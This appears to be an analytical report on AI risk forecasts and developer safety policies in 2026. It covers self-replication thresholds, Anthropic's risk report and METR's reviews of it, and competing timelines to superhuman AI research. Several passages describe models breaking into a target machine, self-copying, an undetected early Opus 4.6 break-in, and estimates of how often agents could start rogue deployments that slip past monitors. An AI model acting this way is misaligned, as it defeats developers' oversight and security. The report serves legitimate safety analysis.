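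Governments have also acted without publishing a forecast. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. The order's focus on foreigners suggests that officials worried about other countries getting the models' abilities. It is weak evidence of how dangerous those abilities were, since a government may prefer to act before it knows how serious a threat is.

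Company leaders have been most outspoken about biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in June warning of AI-derived biological weapons and asking for more safeguards. The signatories know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in appearing responsible and in shaping any rules that follow.

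### Replication in developers' rules

Developers once treated self-replication as a danger that needed its own rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. Under the first version, from September 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of autonomy tasks would have counted as showing early signs of self-replication, and Anthropic would have had to apply stricter safeguards.

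Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them at once. The company regarded this level of skill as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities, such as replication. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds.

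Anthropic has since amended the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for replication. A blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic report*, lists three threats that the company assesses: misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developer intended) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Replication can still come up as one route to harm under misalignment, and the risk report includes the security of model weights among the company's defences.

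OpenAI made a similar change. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 covered replication under "model autonomy", one of four categories that the company tracked and rated, with safeguards tied to the rating. In April 2025 OpenAI moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories. The company studies these and develops tests for them, but does not give them ratings that would require it to act. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or irreversible, and it judged that replication did not yet meet this standard. The ratings reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 were for the three categories tracked since 2025 (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement), so replication apparently still has no rating of its own.

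There is a reasonable case for these changes. A copy does no harm merely by existing, and tests of hacking and long software tasks already cover most of the skills needed for replication. METR had also given tests specific to replication a lower priority.

Palisade's results are evidence against relying on hacking tests alone, which would have shown little difference between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The two models broke into the target machine about equally often, but only Opus 4.6 usually went on to produce a working copy. Tests of long software tasks would probably have detected some of this improvement, but a test of copying measures it directly.

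A threshold also gives outsiders a commitment to hold a company to. Much of the public criticism of version 3.0 concerned the loss of a similar commitment, Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic replied that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors carried on. That argument concerns pausing and doesn't explain why a company should stop reporting how close its models are to replicating. A threshold may make little practical difference to OpenAI at present, since GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating already calls for the company's strongest safeguards. It would matter more for a developer of open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them after release.

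### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August report concluded that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong abilities that they hide, and "very unlikely" that they have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers its defences only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on what the models can't do and on the evidence that they are not misaligned.

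Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

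The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. One episode supports their doubts about detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company's first search for rogue behaviour covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed another set of tests with internet access, including the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

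An earlier METR study came to a similar view of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered mid-February to mid-March 2026 and assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, METR found that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. If an agent made ten independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of being caught, at least one would go undetected about 89% of the time. But catching a single attempt would usually be enough to alert the company.

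A model's limited ability is a sound reason to call its risk low, but ability has to be reassessed with every new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, citing the models it expected to build rather than those it had. If AI is speeding up AI research, a judgement about the July models will go out of date sooner than it would have a year earlier.

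### Two views of 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects that acceleration to continue. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

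The group has often revised its forecasts. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the dates.

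The main cause of the November jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which would put actual progress five months ahead of their scenario.

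METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.2 times due to AI. That is close to what *AI 2027* implies for early 2026, so reality would be several months behind the scenario rather than ahead of it. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the surprisingly high estimate may partly reflect error.

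The new forecast does not depend entirely on one calculation. Several simpler extrapolations, including ones based on staff reports of how much AI helps them and on the share of tasks it automates at Anthropic, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these also rely on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result helps balance measures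 based on well-specified tasks, though failures by one generation of models are weak evidence about how the next will perform.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the best models of 2027 will be well ahead of anything outsiders can test. A state that stole one would then gain much more than a few months' lead, and they warn that China will probably be able to steal the method for training such a system and perhaps the weights too. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, the hacking skills of a closed model from July 2027 would become available to anyone between November 2027 and February 2028. By 2028, a weapons programme might have AI advisers better than any living virologist, but it would still have to produce and test its weapon.

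The argument from slow institutions is most reassuring about biology, where production, testing and management held back even the Soviet programme. It is much less reassuring about cyberattack. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and it is easy to check whether an exploit works. The slow institutions are also often the victims, who take weeks to install an update. On this view, attacks would keep getting faster in 2027 and 2028, and the damage would depend mainly on how quickly organisations repaired their systems. The spread of self-copying agents would likewise depend on how quickly owners cleaned their machines. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, while Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down.

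*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out what the two camps both expect in the years before any "strong" artificial general intelligence. They think AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but that until at least 2029 it will still fail at some routine tasks and be unsuitable for work that demands high assurance. The November forecast makes it doubtful that this period will last that long. Even if it does, unreliability would limit the three risks unequally, because a hacking unit can rerun an agent that fails one time in five, while an escaped agent has nobody to restart it.
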